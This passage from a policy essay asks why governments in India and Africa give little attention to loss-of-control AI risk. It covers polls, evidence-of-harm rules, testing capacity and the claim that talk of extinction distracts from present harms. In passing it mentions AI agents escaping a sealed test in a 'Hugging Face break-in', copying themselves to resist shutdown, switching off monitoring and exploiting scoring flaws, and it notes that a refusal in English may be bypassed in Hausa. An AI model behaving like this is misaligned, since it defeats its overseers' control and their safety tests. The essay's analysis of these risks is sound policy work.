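People in the middle-income countries were less worried but no more excited. Many had no settled opinion, and more than a quarter in the median country had never heard of AI, so their answers don't show that they had considered the dangers and decided these could wait. The group includes Argentina and Malaysia but no low-income country, so the results can't be applied to Ethiopia or Malawi.

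More information would not necessarily make people more afraid. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in many countries people who had heard more about AI felt more optimistic about it, but in about half the countries they were also more likely to expect job losses.

Concern about AI varies a good deal between individual countries. In its survey a year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 48% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, almost the same as the 50% of Americans. In India the figure was 19%, but another 26% gave no answer. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, but by telephone in most of Europe (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

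In other polls, the public is more positive about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in the West. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, adds that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them. Pew, by contrast, found only one country, Israel, where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Question wording may explain much of the difference, because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and a median of 41% chose that answer.

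None of these questions is about losing control of AI. A poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First comes closer. The countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. GZERO Media does not break down the fear of losing control by country, so it is unclear how common it is among Nigerians.

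Governments in poorer countries seem to face little public pressure to be careful about AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more likely to think existing AI rules and safeguards are adequate, even after allowing for age and education. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). That trust could help explain why ministers don't hurry to address AI's risks. It doesn't show that the safeguards work, though, and Bangladeshis who trust their government to regulate AI presumably expect it to know about the worst dangers.

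### Can the risk wait?

The case for waiting is right that basic needs are urgent, but its assumption that extreme risk is distant is questionable. Several people who work on frontier AI think a catastrophe could come within years. They may be wrong, but development is slow. A country with an average income of $2,000 a year that grows by 5% a year per person needs about 40 years to reach $14,000, roughly where the World Bank's high-income group begins. At 8%, which very few countries have sustained, it needs about 25. If there is a serious chance of dangerous AI within 20 years, a country that waits until it is rich may start preparing only after the danger has arrived. Waslekar and colleagues quote an Indian business leader who said in 2025 that even a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 was enough reason for India to prepare.

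The other half of the premise, that the risk arises elsewhere, is correct about where frontier models are built, but the harm could still reach developing countries. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test that was supposed to be sealed off. An engineered virus would cross borders as easily as a natural one, and poor countries would probably get help last. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Poverty makes a country more vulnerable to disasters that begin abroad, which is a reason to pay attention to them, though the country may be unable to do anything to prevent them.

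Waiting can also cause problems because governments keep buying technology in the meantime. Iluobe and Selvan warn of lock-in, where a country finds it hard to change its infrastructure, standards and suppliers once it has settled on them. Waslekar and colleagues report that India imports nearly 85% of its semiconductor chips and that most of its start-ups and businesses rely on foreign clouds and models. A government that is about to put AI agents into its tax office or electricity grid could ask for activity logs, a duty to report incidents and a way to run the service without the AI. Such terms are much easier to get before signing than five years later. They would help with what Stix and colleagues call a deviation or a bounded loss of control, but would be useless against a worldwide takeover. Lock-in is therefore a good argument for early attention to AI safety, but a weaker one for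 early attention to extinction.

The remaining reason is a scarcity of resources. This is a good reason for Malawi not to run a laboratory that tests frontier models, but naming loss of control in a strategy or asking one official to read the main reports on it would cost almost nothing. At the BRICS summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, praised what AI could do against poverty and in the same speech backed a call for outside checks on AI companies, without having to cut health services to do so.

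In a ministry where only a handful of people understand AI, attention to extreme AI risk still takes time from other work, and other unlikely disasters compete for that time. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years is only one in a thousand, far below the estimates that alarm people in the industry. For India, with more than 1.4 billion people, that amounts to an expected loss of 1.4 million lives. Tuberculosis kills roughly 3 million Indians in ten years. On these numbers, extreme AI risk would be one of the country's major health problems, though smaller than tuberculosis. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and doctors know how to treat tuberculosis, whereas nobody knows how many lives an extra official working on AI in Delhi would save. The calculation is therefore a reason to look into the risk, but not to move money out of the tuberculosis budget.

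### Poor countries and the bomb

Poor countries have taken up remote, global dangers before. In April 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India had been independent for less than seven years, had no nuclear weapons and was far poorer than it is now.

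Developing countries later did much of the work on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort with Austria and Ireland, a Costa Rican diplomat chaired the negotiations, and 122 states voted for the text in 2017. The preparations included a series of conferences on what nuclear war would do to people in countries that had no part in it. A 2013 study by the physician Ira Helfand estimated that even a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan could disrupt harvests worldwide and put two billion people at risk of famine. With such findings, diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons could explain at home why the subject mattered.

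Small island states did something similar on climate change. They formed an alliance in 1990, when the worst sea-level rise was still decades away and nearly all emissions came from other countries. Some members, such as Singapore, are rich, but Kiribati, Tuvalu and Vanuatu had tiny foreign ministries and relied partly on lawyers in London. In 1994 the alliance put forward the first draft of a protocol to cut emissions. Its members pushed for the 1.5°C goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and Vanuatu led the campaign that resulted in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations.

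The islands had urgent needs and few officials, and the danger was distant and came from elsewhere, so by the argument for waiting, they should have left all this until later. The two examples show that poverty alone does not prevent a country from paying attention to such risks. However, they are famous because the countries did pay attention, so they cannot show how often that happens.

### What is different about AI

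Small island states could argue that rising seas threatened them in particular, since a one-metre rise would ruin Tuvalu but not Germany. Human extinction threatens every country alike, so each government can leave the work of preventing it to others.

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether one is likely. By contrast, survivors of Hiroshima and of the Pacific tests could describe what a nuclear weapon does, and tide gauges record the rising sea. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at IIT Madras whom Waslekar and colleagues interviewed, takes comfort from humanity's survival under the nuclear threat, which remains: "But we are still there, too!" This reasoning is flawed because only people who have survived can offer it. Their survival may also be partly due to treaties and restraint, some of which non-nuclear states demanded.

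A bigger difference may be that developing countries want AI. Most supporters of the ban treaty had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, so they gave up very little. Ministers who warn about frontier AI are criticising companies whose products they hope to use in schools and hospitals. Coal is a closer comparison. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, India, which depended on coal for most of its electricity, objected to a promise to "phase out" coal power, and the final text said "phase down". An Indian minister might likewise see limits on AI as rich countries restricting a technology after benefiting from it themselves, although limits on training the most powerful models would bind only a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, and would not affect a service like Bhashini. The models India buys would improve more slowly, but that would be a much smaller loss than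 giving up electricity.

Both campaigns were also slow. The islands' alliance was 25 years old when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and 72 years passed between Hiroshima and the ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Governments that waited to become rich before starting a similar effort on AI would be assuming that the danger will also take decades to arrive.

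## Focus on implementation as a reason

Waslekar and colleagues further explain India's neglect by writing that the people who make its AI policy concentrate on implementation, and that the country has no institution dedicated to foresight, the organised use of scenarios, forecasts and exercises to study what might happen. A government could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe within ten years and still do nothing, because no office has the job of thinking about it. Waslekar and colleagues add that a short-term approach is "attractive for the domain ministry" but can be very risky for national security.

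Unlike the argument from poverty, this one could apply to a rich country. If it is correct, a fairly cheap change in how the government is organised might solve the problem, but economic growth will not.

### A ministry with two jobs

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* make the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, India's domain ministry for AI, responsible for both its adoption and its regulation. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission was once responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety.

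According to Waslekar and colleagues, the ministry makes AI policy in consultation with NITI Aayog, with "vital input" from the IT industry. They could not tell what the National Security Council contributed. At a July 2025 panel, Pankaj Saran, the former deputy national security adviser, had said that operational ministries were driving AI policy and that little was being heard from security officials, whose work was "not visible, but it is being done". He added that India's nuclear programme had also begun with a heavy emphasis on civilian uses. Founding Fuel summarised the panel in *India's AI Gambit*, which has the same title as the later paper. But secret work on military AI or cyberattacks would not necessarily cover loss of control.

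The criticism is now partly out of date. On 16 April 2026 the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across ministries, according to Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan*. Security officials have a seat on the group through a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat, according to NDTV Profit's *Govt Sets Up High-Level AI Governance Group to Steer Policy, Jobs Impact*.

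The committee behind India's guidelines had suggested that the government's principal scientific adviser lead the group, but the government chose the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. It also added "Economic" to the proposed name. The group is supposed to study emerging risks, but much of its mandate concerns jobs and a ten-year plan for deploying AI. It will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Business Standard lists the criteria as data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity of the labour market to adjust. A use could therefore be deferred because too few people have the right training, but the criteria include danger only so far as the law already covers it.

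### How a risk drops out of view

An official in a technology ministry might receive a warning about deepfake videos that lure pensioners into fake investment schemes. In the same week, the official might receive another about AI agents that might one day copy themselves between data centres and resist being shut down.

When a minister has promised results from AI, officials have reason to focus on risks that could prevent those results. In India, a new government group will direct money to selected uses of AI that can show results in 12 to 18 months, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. Deepfake fraud threatens those results because people who have been cheated stop trusting the technology, while a loss of control over AI agents probably won't affect them in that time.

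The official then asks for evidence. The pensioners have complained to the police, so there are names, dates and sums of money. The evidence about the agents consists of research papers and some alarming tests in other countries. The official next asks which law applies. India's information technology act and criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake, but no Indian statute was written for software that resists its operator. The first warning goes to a police unit and gets a budget. Nobody opens a file on the second, although nobody has decided that the danger is small.

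Iluobe and Selvan describe much the same process in Africa. Near-term harms have identifiable victims, create political pressure at home and fit familiar kinds of regulation, while structural risks are diffuse and hard to turn into a specific policy. They also point out that deepfakes often hurt politicians directly, so those politicians already know about the problem from experience.

This account is plausible, but Iluobe and Selvan reached it by reasoning, not by interviewing officials. One passage in India's guidelines suggests that it needs adjusting. The committee wanted an early review of the law against prenatal sex determination, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so enable illegal sex selection. It cited no case of AI being used this way. Indian officials can apparently act before there is evidence of harm from AI when the harm is an old one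 and a law against it already exists. Loss of control is a new kind of harm that no existing law covers, and the lack of a law may matter as much as the fact that nobody has yet been harmed.

Britain fits the theory less well. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department, which also promotes AI adoption, so putting a technology ministry in charge doesn't by itself keep extreme risk off the agenda. Britain assigned work on that risk to a separate unit with its own staff and money, and India could do the same inside its IT ministry.

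### The evidence-of-harm rule

The committee's principle was that India should assess risks on "empirical evidence of harm", much of it from the proposed incident database. India would likewise use experience with voluntary safeguards to decide which of them to make binding. The committee did not apply this principle to its own list of risks, which it drew from existing literature. In effect, researchers can put a risk such as loss of control on the list, but how seriously regulators take it depends on recorded harm.

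The principle cannot work for a danger that would kill everyone the first time it fully occurred. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 10,000 each year in one world and 1 in 50 in another, and that in both the disaster would come without warning. Over ten years, the chance of extinction would be 0.1% in the first world and 18% in the second. But any officials still alive after those ten years would find no record of AI extinction in either world, even if both had kept perfect records of AI incidents. Better record-keeping therefore wouldn't help them tell a negligible danger from an enormous one.

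The rule does eventually work for disasters that people survive, but they learn only after the first one has happened. If the first disaster is an engineered virus, it might kill millions of people.

### What the rule protects against

There are good reasons for the rule. People can imagine endless disasters, and a government that acted on all of them would do little else. Officials could also use an imagined danger as an excuse to control a technology they disliked, and nobody could prove them wrong.

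Excessive caution also does harm. In 2010 India halted the release of a genetically modified aubergine because of possible harm to health and the environment. Bangladesh approved the same crop three years later, and studies there found that farmers who grew it used less pesticide. In March 2024 India's IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models there. It dropped that demand the same month and asked for labels instead, which Waslekar and colleagues describe as a softening. A permit system would probably have hurt Indian start-ups more than Google, which can afford the legal work.

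These arguments are much weaker against investigating a speculative risk than against banning or licensing things because of it. A doctor needs strong evidence before operating but only a reasonable suspicion before ordering a scan. A government could likewise require evidence of harm before it restricts AI companies, and much less before it pays a few people to study loss of control. The committee left such foresight work until India's AI ecosystem "matures", but a country that is just choosing its suppliers and writing its rules would benefit from it sooner.

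### Near misses and laboratory tests

The thought experiment assumed that disaster comes without warning. If smaller failures come first, a database could record them, and the rule might work. Airlines have long asked pilots to report near misses, usually without fear of punishment, so that investigators can learn from them.

It is unclear whether India's database would include near misses, because the *India AI Governance Guidelines* define an AI incident in two ways. The main text uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which an incident must lead to a specific harm, directly or indirectly. The glossary also counts unpredictable behaviour "potentially causing harm". An agent that escaped from its sandbox and was caught before it damaged anything would count only under the glossary's definition. The government could settle this with one sentence when it designs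 the database.

If the database covers only incidents in India, it will also leave out most early signs of trouble with frontier models. The committee wants data on AI risks "in the Indian context", which makes sense for caste bias or fraud in Hindi. But the clearest warning so far, the Hugging Face break-in, came from an American company's test and hit an American company's servers.

Laboratory tests could provide evidence before anyone is hurt. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, or whether it tries to switch off its monitoring. The committee already accepts this kind of evidence in its regulatory sandboxes, where companies would have to publish what they tested, which guardrails they applied and what risks they observed. Vaishnaw went further in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conceding that risk management worldwide suffers from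 "significant evidence gaps" and highlighting model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments.

An if-then commitment sets out in advance which test result will trigger which precaution. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, then the developer restricts access to the model. This answers much of the worry about spending money on speculative risks, since the expensive precautions take effect only when a model fails the test. Somebody still has to pay for the testing. Tests also measure what a model can do under certain conditions, not how likely a catastrophe is, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Test results are weaker evidence than a count of fraud victims, but nobody can count the victims of an unprecedented danger in time to act on it.

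The ministry may already be giving weight to this kind of evidence. Vaishnaw said on 8 October 2026 that a consultation paper would appear within a month. In December the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models to explain why the paper was late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). There was worldwide concern about AI and encryption at the time, mostly about what AI might make possible rather than thefts that had already happened. The delay is a small sign, but it suggests that a ministry focused on implementation can take account of frontier AI developments before anyone has been harmed.

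### Who would run the tests

Few developing countries could run such tests now. Waslekar and colleagues write that India, despite its AI Safety Institute, lacks the institutional infrastructure to study misalignment or self-improving AI. The guidelines committee admitted that public officials often lack the technical grounding to evaluate the AI they buy.

Africa has still less technical capacity. Even Kenya, the only African member of the safety institutes' network, has a regulatory sandbox under its Communications Authority but still needs the capacity to test imported frontier systems, according to *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026). Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues that countries without this capacity depend on evidence that others produce. She reports that Costa Rica's science minister made a similar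 point at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, saying that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

If a government acts only on evidence but cannot produce its own evidence about frontier models, foreign companies and institutes in practice decide which risks it worries about.

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that borrowed evidence can also be wrong. Developers mostly design and check their safety tests in Western conditions, and a system that passes there may fail where infrastructure is weaker. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, yet in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a model gives bad advice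 during an outbreak, a clinic with one nurse and no power may be less likely to catch the mistake than a hospital with spare staff.

Ireri and colleagues break a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (how far the two come into contact). The hazard may be the same in London and Lagos while vulnerability and exposure differ. They also propose counting harm as severe when it reaches 5% of a country's GDP, or when thousands of people are killed or gravely injured. OpenAI's safety framework counts economic harm as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but roughly 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya without coming near OpenAI's threshold.

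Their conclusion about loss of control is more surprising. They looked for forms of misalignment specific to Africa and found none. A model that learns to exploit flaws in its scoring will do so wherever people use it, although African conditions may expose failures that remain hidden elsewhere. African testers therefore don't need to repeat all of the British institute's work. They could concentrate on what others overlook, such as whether a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents in English also refuses in Hausa. If it doesn't, anyone with a translation tool could get around the English refusal.

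Ireri and colleagues recommend that testers start from known harms, such as ethnic massacres or infrastructure failures, and ask how frontier AI could make them much worse. They acknowledge that this method handles genuinely new risks poorly. India's evidence rule has the same weakness. The method would serve Nigeria well against AI-generated incitement, but it would be less useful against an AI system that nobody can stop.

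Money limits what testers can do, though some of the work is affordable. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a computer that can run a mid-sized open-weight model costs $4,500 to $9,000, while the equipment for the largest models costs from $40,000 to over $300,000, even second-hand. A university could afford the computer for mid-sized models. Finding and keeping people who know how to design the tests is probably harder.

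Orembo suggests that African countries share the burden through a regional safety institute under the African Union. That is more realistic than 54 national ones. But she is mainly concerned with harms from institutions using AI badly, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, so her proposed institute might do little on extreme risk unless governments asked it to.

A lack of capacity can also become a reason for delay. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said at the Geneva meeting that the Global South must first close "glaring capacity gaps" if it is to take a meaningful part in governing AI. This is true for testing frontier models. However, governments rarely build capacity to study a risk that no official has asked about, so a government that waits for capacity before taking an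 interest may develop neither the capacity nor the interest.

### Do technology companies steer governments?

Some critics, including Iluobe and Selvan, think the focus on implementation partly reflects the influence of large technology firms. Waslekar and colleagues say India, as a major customer, could keep out dangerous models if it had the courage to resist pressure from "influential and wealthy big tech companies".

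Companies do have access to policymakers. An expert committee advises India's new governance group on emerging capabilities and risks, and Business Standard names two engineering professors and three industry bodies (Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology) among its members. The guidelines had suggested including experts on national security, but Business Standard names none. Technology companies also contributed to Nigeria's strategy. The clinic programme involves a different kind of influence, since a health ministry that receives free AI tools from OpenAI has a reason not to ask awkward questions about the company's models.

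The companies' access does not prove that they influenced policy, because Indian and African governments had their own reasons for wanting rapid adoption and might have written the same documents without the companies' involvement. Some of the pressure for adoption comes from universities. Mitesh Khapra, who heads the language research group AI4Bharat at IIT Madras, told an interviewer for Waslekar and colleagues that "sometimes we over-worry" about bias and that India could begin with uses where bias matters less.

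Companies also don't all push in one direction, and an industry can take advanced AI very seriously while still encouraging a government to speed up. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that discuss catastrophe more openly than most governments do. At the 2025 panel in India, the most urgent warning about advanced AI came partly from a businessman, Srikanth Velamakanni, who runs the AI company Fractal. He put the chance of human-level AI within five years at 50% to 60% and compared preparing for it to planning for an asteroid strike. But he also wanted India to build models that lead towards such AI, and he dismissed the focus on everyday uses, saying it ignored strategic advantage. In Founding Fuel's account, he said little about how to keep such systems under control.

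An earlier draft of India's guidelines drew more than 2,500 comments from companies, universities, government bodies and others. A researcher with access to them could test the claim about corporate influence by checking whether passages on risk became weaker between the draft and the final text, and whether companies had asked for those changes. Without such a comparison, corporate lobbying is a plausible contributor to the neglect of extreme risk, but there is little evidence that it caused any particular omission.

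Companies have more control over the evidence. A safety institute in Nairobi or Chennai would need the companies' consent to test unreleased models, as the British one does. Ireri and colleagues advise African researchers to seek computing grants from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the developers whose models those researchers would be testing.

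## The charge that extinction talk distracts from present harm

A busy ministry might still take up extreme risk if local researchers and campaigners pressed it to. In many developing countries few of them do, and some think that talk of human extinction does harm by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting. The charge became prominent in 2023, when an editorial in the journal *Nature* called such talk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

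### What the critics say

Indian AI scholars often argue that discussing extreme risks could divert attention from access, affordability and control over data, according to Waslekar and colleagues, who call the argument valid but say it leaves out long-term threats to national security. However, the researchers they interviewed were making several different points.

Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, who founded the group AI and Tech Ethics, comes closest to making this charge. He said that the "existential risk framing will never be central to India's discourse" because India's challenges are practical, such as biased datasets, misuse of surveillance, opaque governance and dependence on fragile supply chains. Jai Asundi, who directs a policy research centre, finds it hard to believe that AI will benefit all Indians when cities and villages have such unequal access to it.

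Mitesh Khapra said that people "over-worry" about bias, which is a present harm. He was concerned that this worry would slow adoption, which is almost the reverse of the charge that extinction talk distracts from present harm. Srinivasa Chakravarthy compared AI with nuclear energy and said the outcome depends on the culture of the people who use it.

The people interviewed showed little interest in extinction, but their interviews are weak evidence that such views shape policy. The Indian government's guidelines still listed loss of control as a risk.

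Singh and Vale write in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that far-off apocalypses "distract from the real military, economic and environmental hazards" that the South faces. They wrote the essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that people in rich countries mostly set the research agenda, and so decide which problems get the limited funding.

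In July 2026 two coalitions addressed a joint statement to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. In the full text, published by the African policy organisation CIPESA (2026), they say that AI development has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that international declarations have "consistently ignored and underplayed" harm to human rights, democracy, the environment and marginalised people. They blame corporate power for this and never mention extinction, so their statement supports the complaint about neglected harms but not the claim that extinction talk caused the neglect.

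This debate mixes arguments about attention, motives, and what the word "existential" should mean. Someone can accept one of them and reject the others.

### Does extinction talk crowd out present harm?

The argument about attention runs as follows:

1. Attention and money for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more.
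4. So people should talk less about extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the second premise in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Later experiments also asked how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

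The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
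| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Only the −0.42 in Study 2 suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger Study 3, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

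None of the samples came from a developing country. Studies 1 and 3 recruited only Americans, and Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The results might differ in Kenya or India, where many people have heard little about AI.

The experiments also measured opinions, not how institutions use limited staff. A participant can raise both ratings at once, but a ministry with three AI specialists has to divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the study is evidence against simple distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

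Talk of extinction may draw little public attention away from present harms in any case. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

For governments, the evidence is mostly examples. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing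 to prevent extinction. The paper's examples come from rich countries, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Developing countries provide a rough test of this charge. If extinction talk crowds out attention to present harm, governments that hardly mention extinction should have more time to deal with present harm. African governments hardly mention it, yet there was little activity on AI safety in Africa, according to the index that Segun and colleagues used. Poverty and small ministries may explain the low activity, but extinction talk can't have crowded out much where there was so little of it.

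Extinction talk could still do damage through international meetings, which influence what donors fund. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary, describe how the AI summits changed. The 2023 Bletchley summit concentrated on the safety of frontier models. The 2025 Paris summit celebrated investment and treated regulation as a possible obstacle, and a summit in Kigali the same year stressed development and gave less attention to systemic risk. If declarations still underplayed present harms by then, enthusiasm for investment is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

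### Whose interests the warnings serve

The argument about motives has these steps:

1. Many of the most prominent warnings come from AI companies and rich states.
2. Both gain from them. Companies attract investors or win rules that keep out rivals, and rich states get to set the agenda.
3. So poorer countries should disregard the warnings.

Critics on the left and the right make versions of this charge. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suits it, according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are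 a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

The colonial version of the charge concerns whose future counts. TRT World's *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* attacks longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. The article links it to what the researcher Abeba Birhane calls "digital colonialism", in which a technological elite decides what is good for humanity. Singh and Vale object to Bostrom's view that it would be a loss if humanity never reached "technological maturity", which includes the ability to settle other planets. They see this view as reflecting the same drive to accumulate capital that already impoverishes the South.

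That may be a fair criticism of Bostrom, but people can oppose extinction without sharing his view of space. Extinction would kill everyone alive today, and more than four-fifths of them live in developing countries.

People who stand to gain from a warning may deserve less trust, but the warning can still be true. A company that sells flood insurance profits from fear of floods, yet it may still be right that a flood is coming. Motive matters most when listeners have little other evidence, as with Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. It matters much less for the Hugging Face break-in, because outside investigators could read the records.

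Financial interests can also lead people to play down danger rather than exaggerate it. As Swoboda and colleagues note, tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. OpenAI's admissions about its agents were followed by a lawsuit, a poor result if they were meant as marketing. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before he could cash in his shares. Investors who dismiss the danger may also have money at stake.

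Some Indian commentators distrust the people warning of extinction but do not dismiss the danger. A columnist in The Indian Express writes in *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* that warnings from people with commercial interests should "inform public policy, not determine it", and that one can reject the prediction and still take precautions. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that the company leaders are self-serving but think ignoring them could be catastrophic.

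Doubts about the motives of people who warn of extinction are a better reason to examine the remedy they propose than to dismiss the risk. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised never to acquire any. India refused to sign, and a senior Indian politician called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India could object to the treaty without believing that nuclear weapons were harmless. A government today could likewise take loss of control seriously and still oppose a licensing system that only the largest AI companies could afford.

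One of the two coalitions takes much the same position. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a May submission to the UN, says that debates on AI safety "tend to be dominated by a pro-industry approach". But it also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and calls for binding rules, compulsory risk assessments and precaution as the starting point, which people who fear extinction often call for too.

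### What "existential" should cover

The argument about meaning is mainly that of Singh and Vale:

1. An outcome that ruins a people is existential for them, even if the rest of humanity survives.
2. AI is already helping to cause such outcomes in parts of the Global South.
3. So these outcomes deserve the word, and more concern than a future superintelligence.

They call them "existentially adverse outcomes" and claim that these outcomes are as large and as morally significant as the usual extinction scenarios. Like Ireri and colleagues, they assume that a danger depends on the hazard itself and on how exposed and vulnerable people are.

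Their examples don't fully support their claims. They cite a UN panel's 2021 report that forces in Libya had used drones able to find targets on their own, but the drone model was Turkish, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the North tests weapons on the South. For civilian deaths, they cite a 2012 report on drones, which human pilots flew remotely at the time. They also expected chatbots to displace call-centre workers in places such as the Philippines and so threaten their survival. The Philippine outsourcing industry instead grew from about 1.3 million workers in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, although AI has improved a great deal since. Finally, they describe how poorer countries bear much of the harm from mining and electronic waste. That is a serious injustice, but AI accounts for only part of it.

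In a more troubling example from Gaza, The Nation cites reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill, and other software to track them to their family homes. Many people died while the software did what its users wanted, so a government that watched only for AI escaping control would miss such harm.

Widening the word would therefore help draw attention to slow damage, which Singh and Vale say gets less interest than sudden disasters that are easy to picture. It would also cover the destruction of a people while humanity survives, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. Singh and Vale point out that Bostrom does include futures that are "dismally and irremediably flawed", and ask why widespread misery in the South would not qualify.

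The main drawback is that one word would then cover problems with different remedies. Unemployment insurance and retraining could help call-centre workers in Manila but would do nothing about a model that copies itself to avoid being shut down. A ministry could also start an electronic-waste programme and report that it had dealt with existential risk from AI. And most of Singh and Vale's examples are recoverable, unlike extinction. An economy can replace lost jobs, though slowly and painfully.

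Officials could keep most of the benefit simply by saying whose existence is at stake. When small island states call rising seas an existential threat, people understand that they mean a threat to those states, not to all of humanity. Officials could likewise specify whether a threat is to a community, a state or the species. Each claim would then need its own evidence, and threats to a community or a state would not have to be linked to human extinction to be considered important.

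### The nuclear comparison

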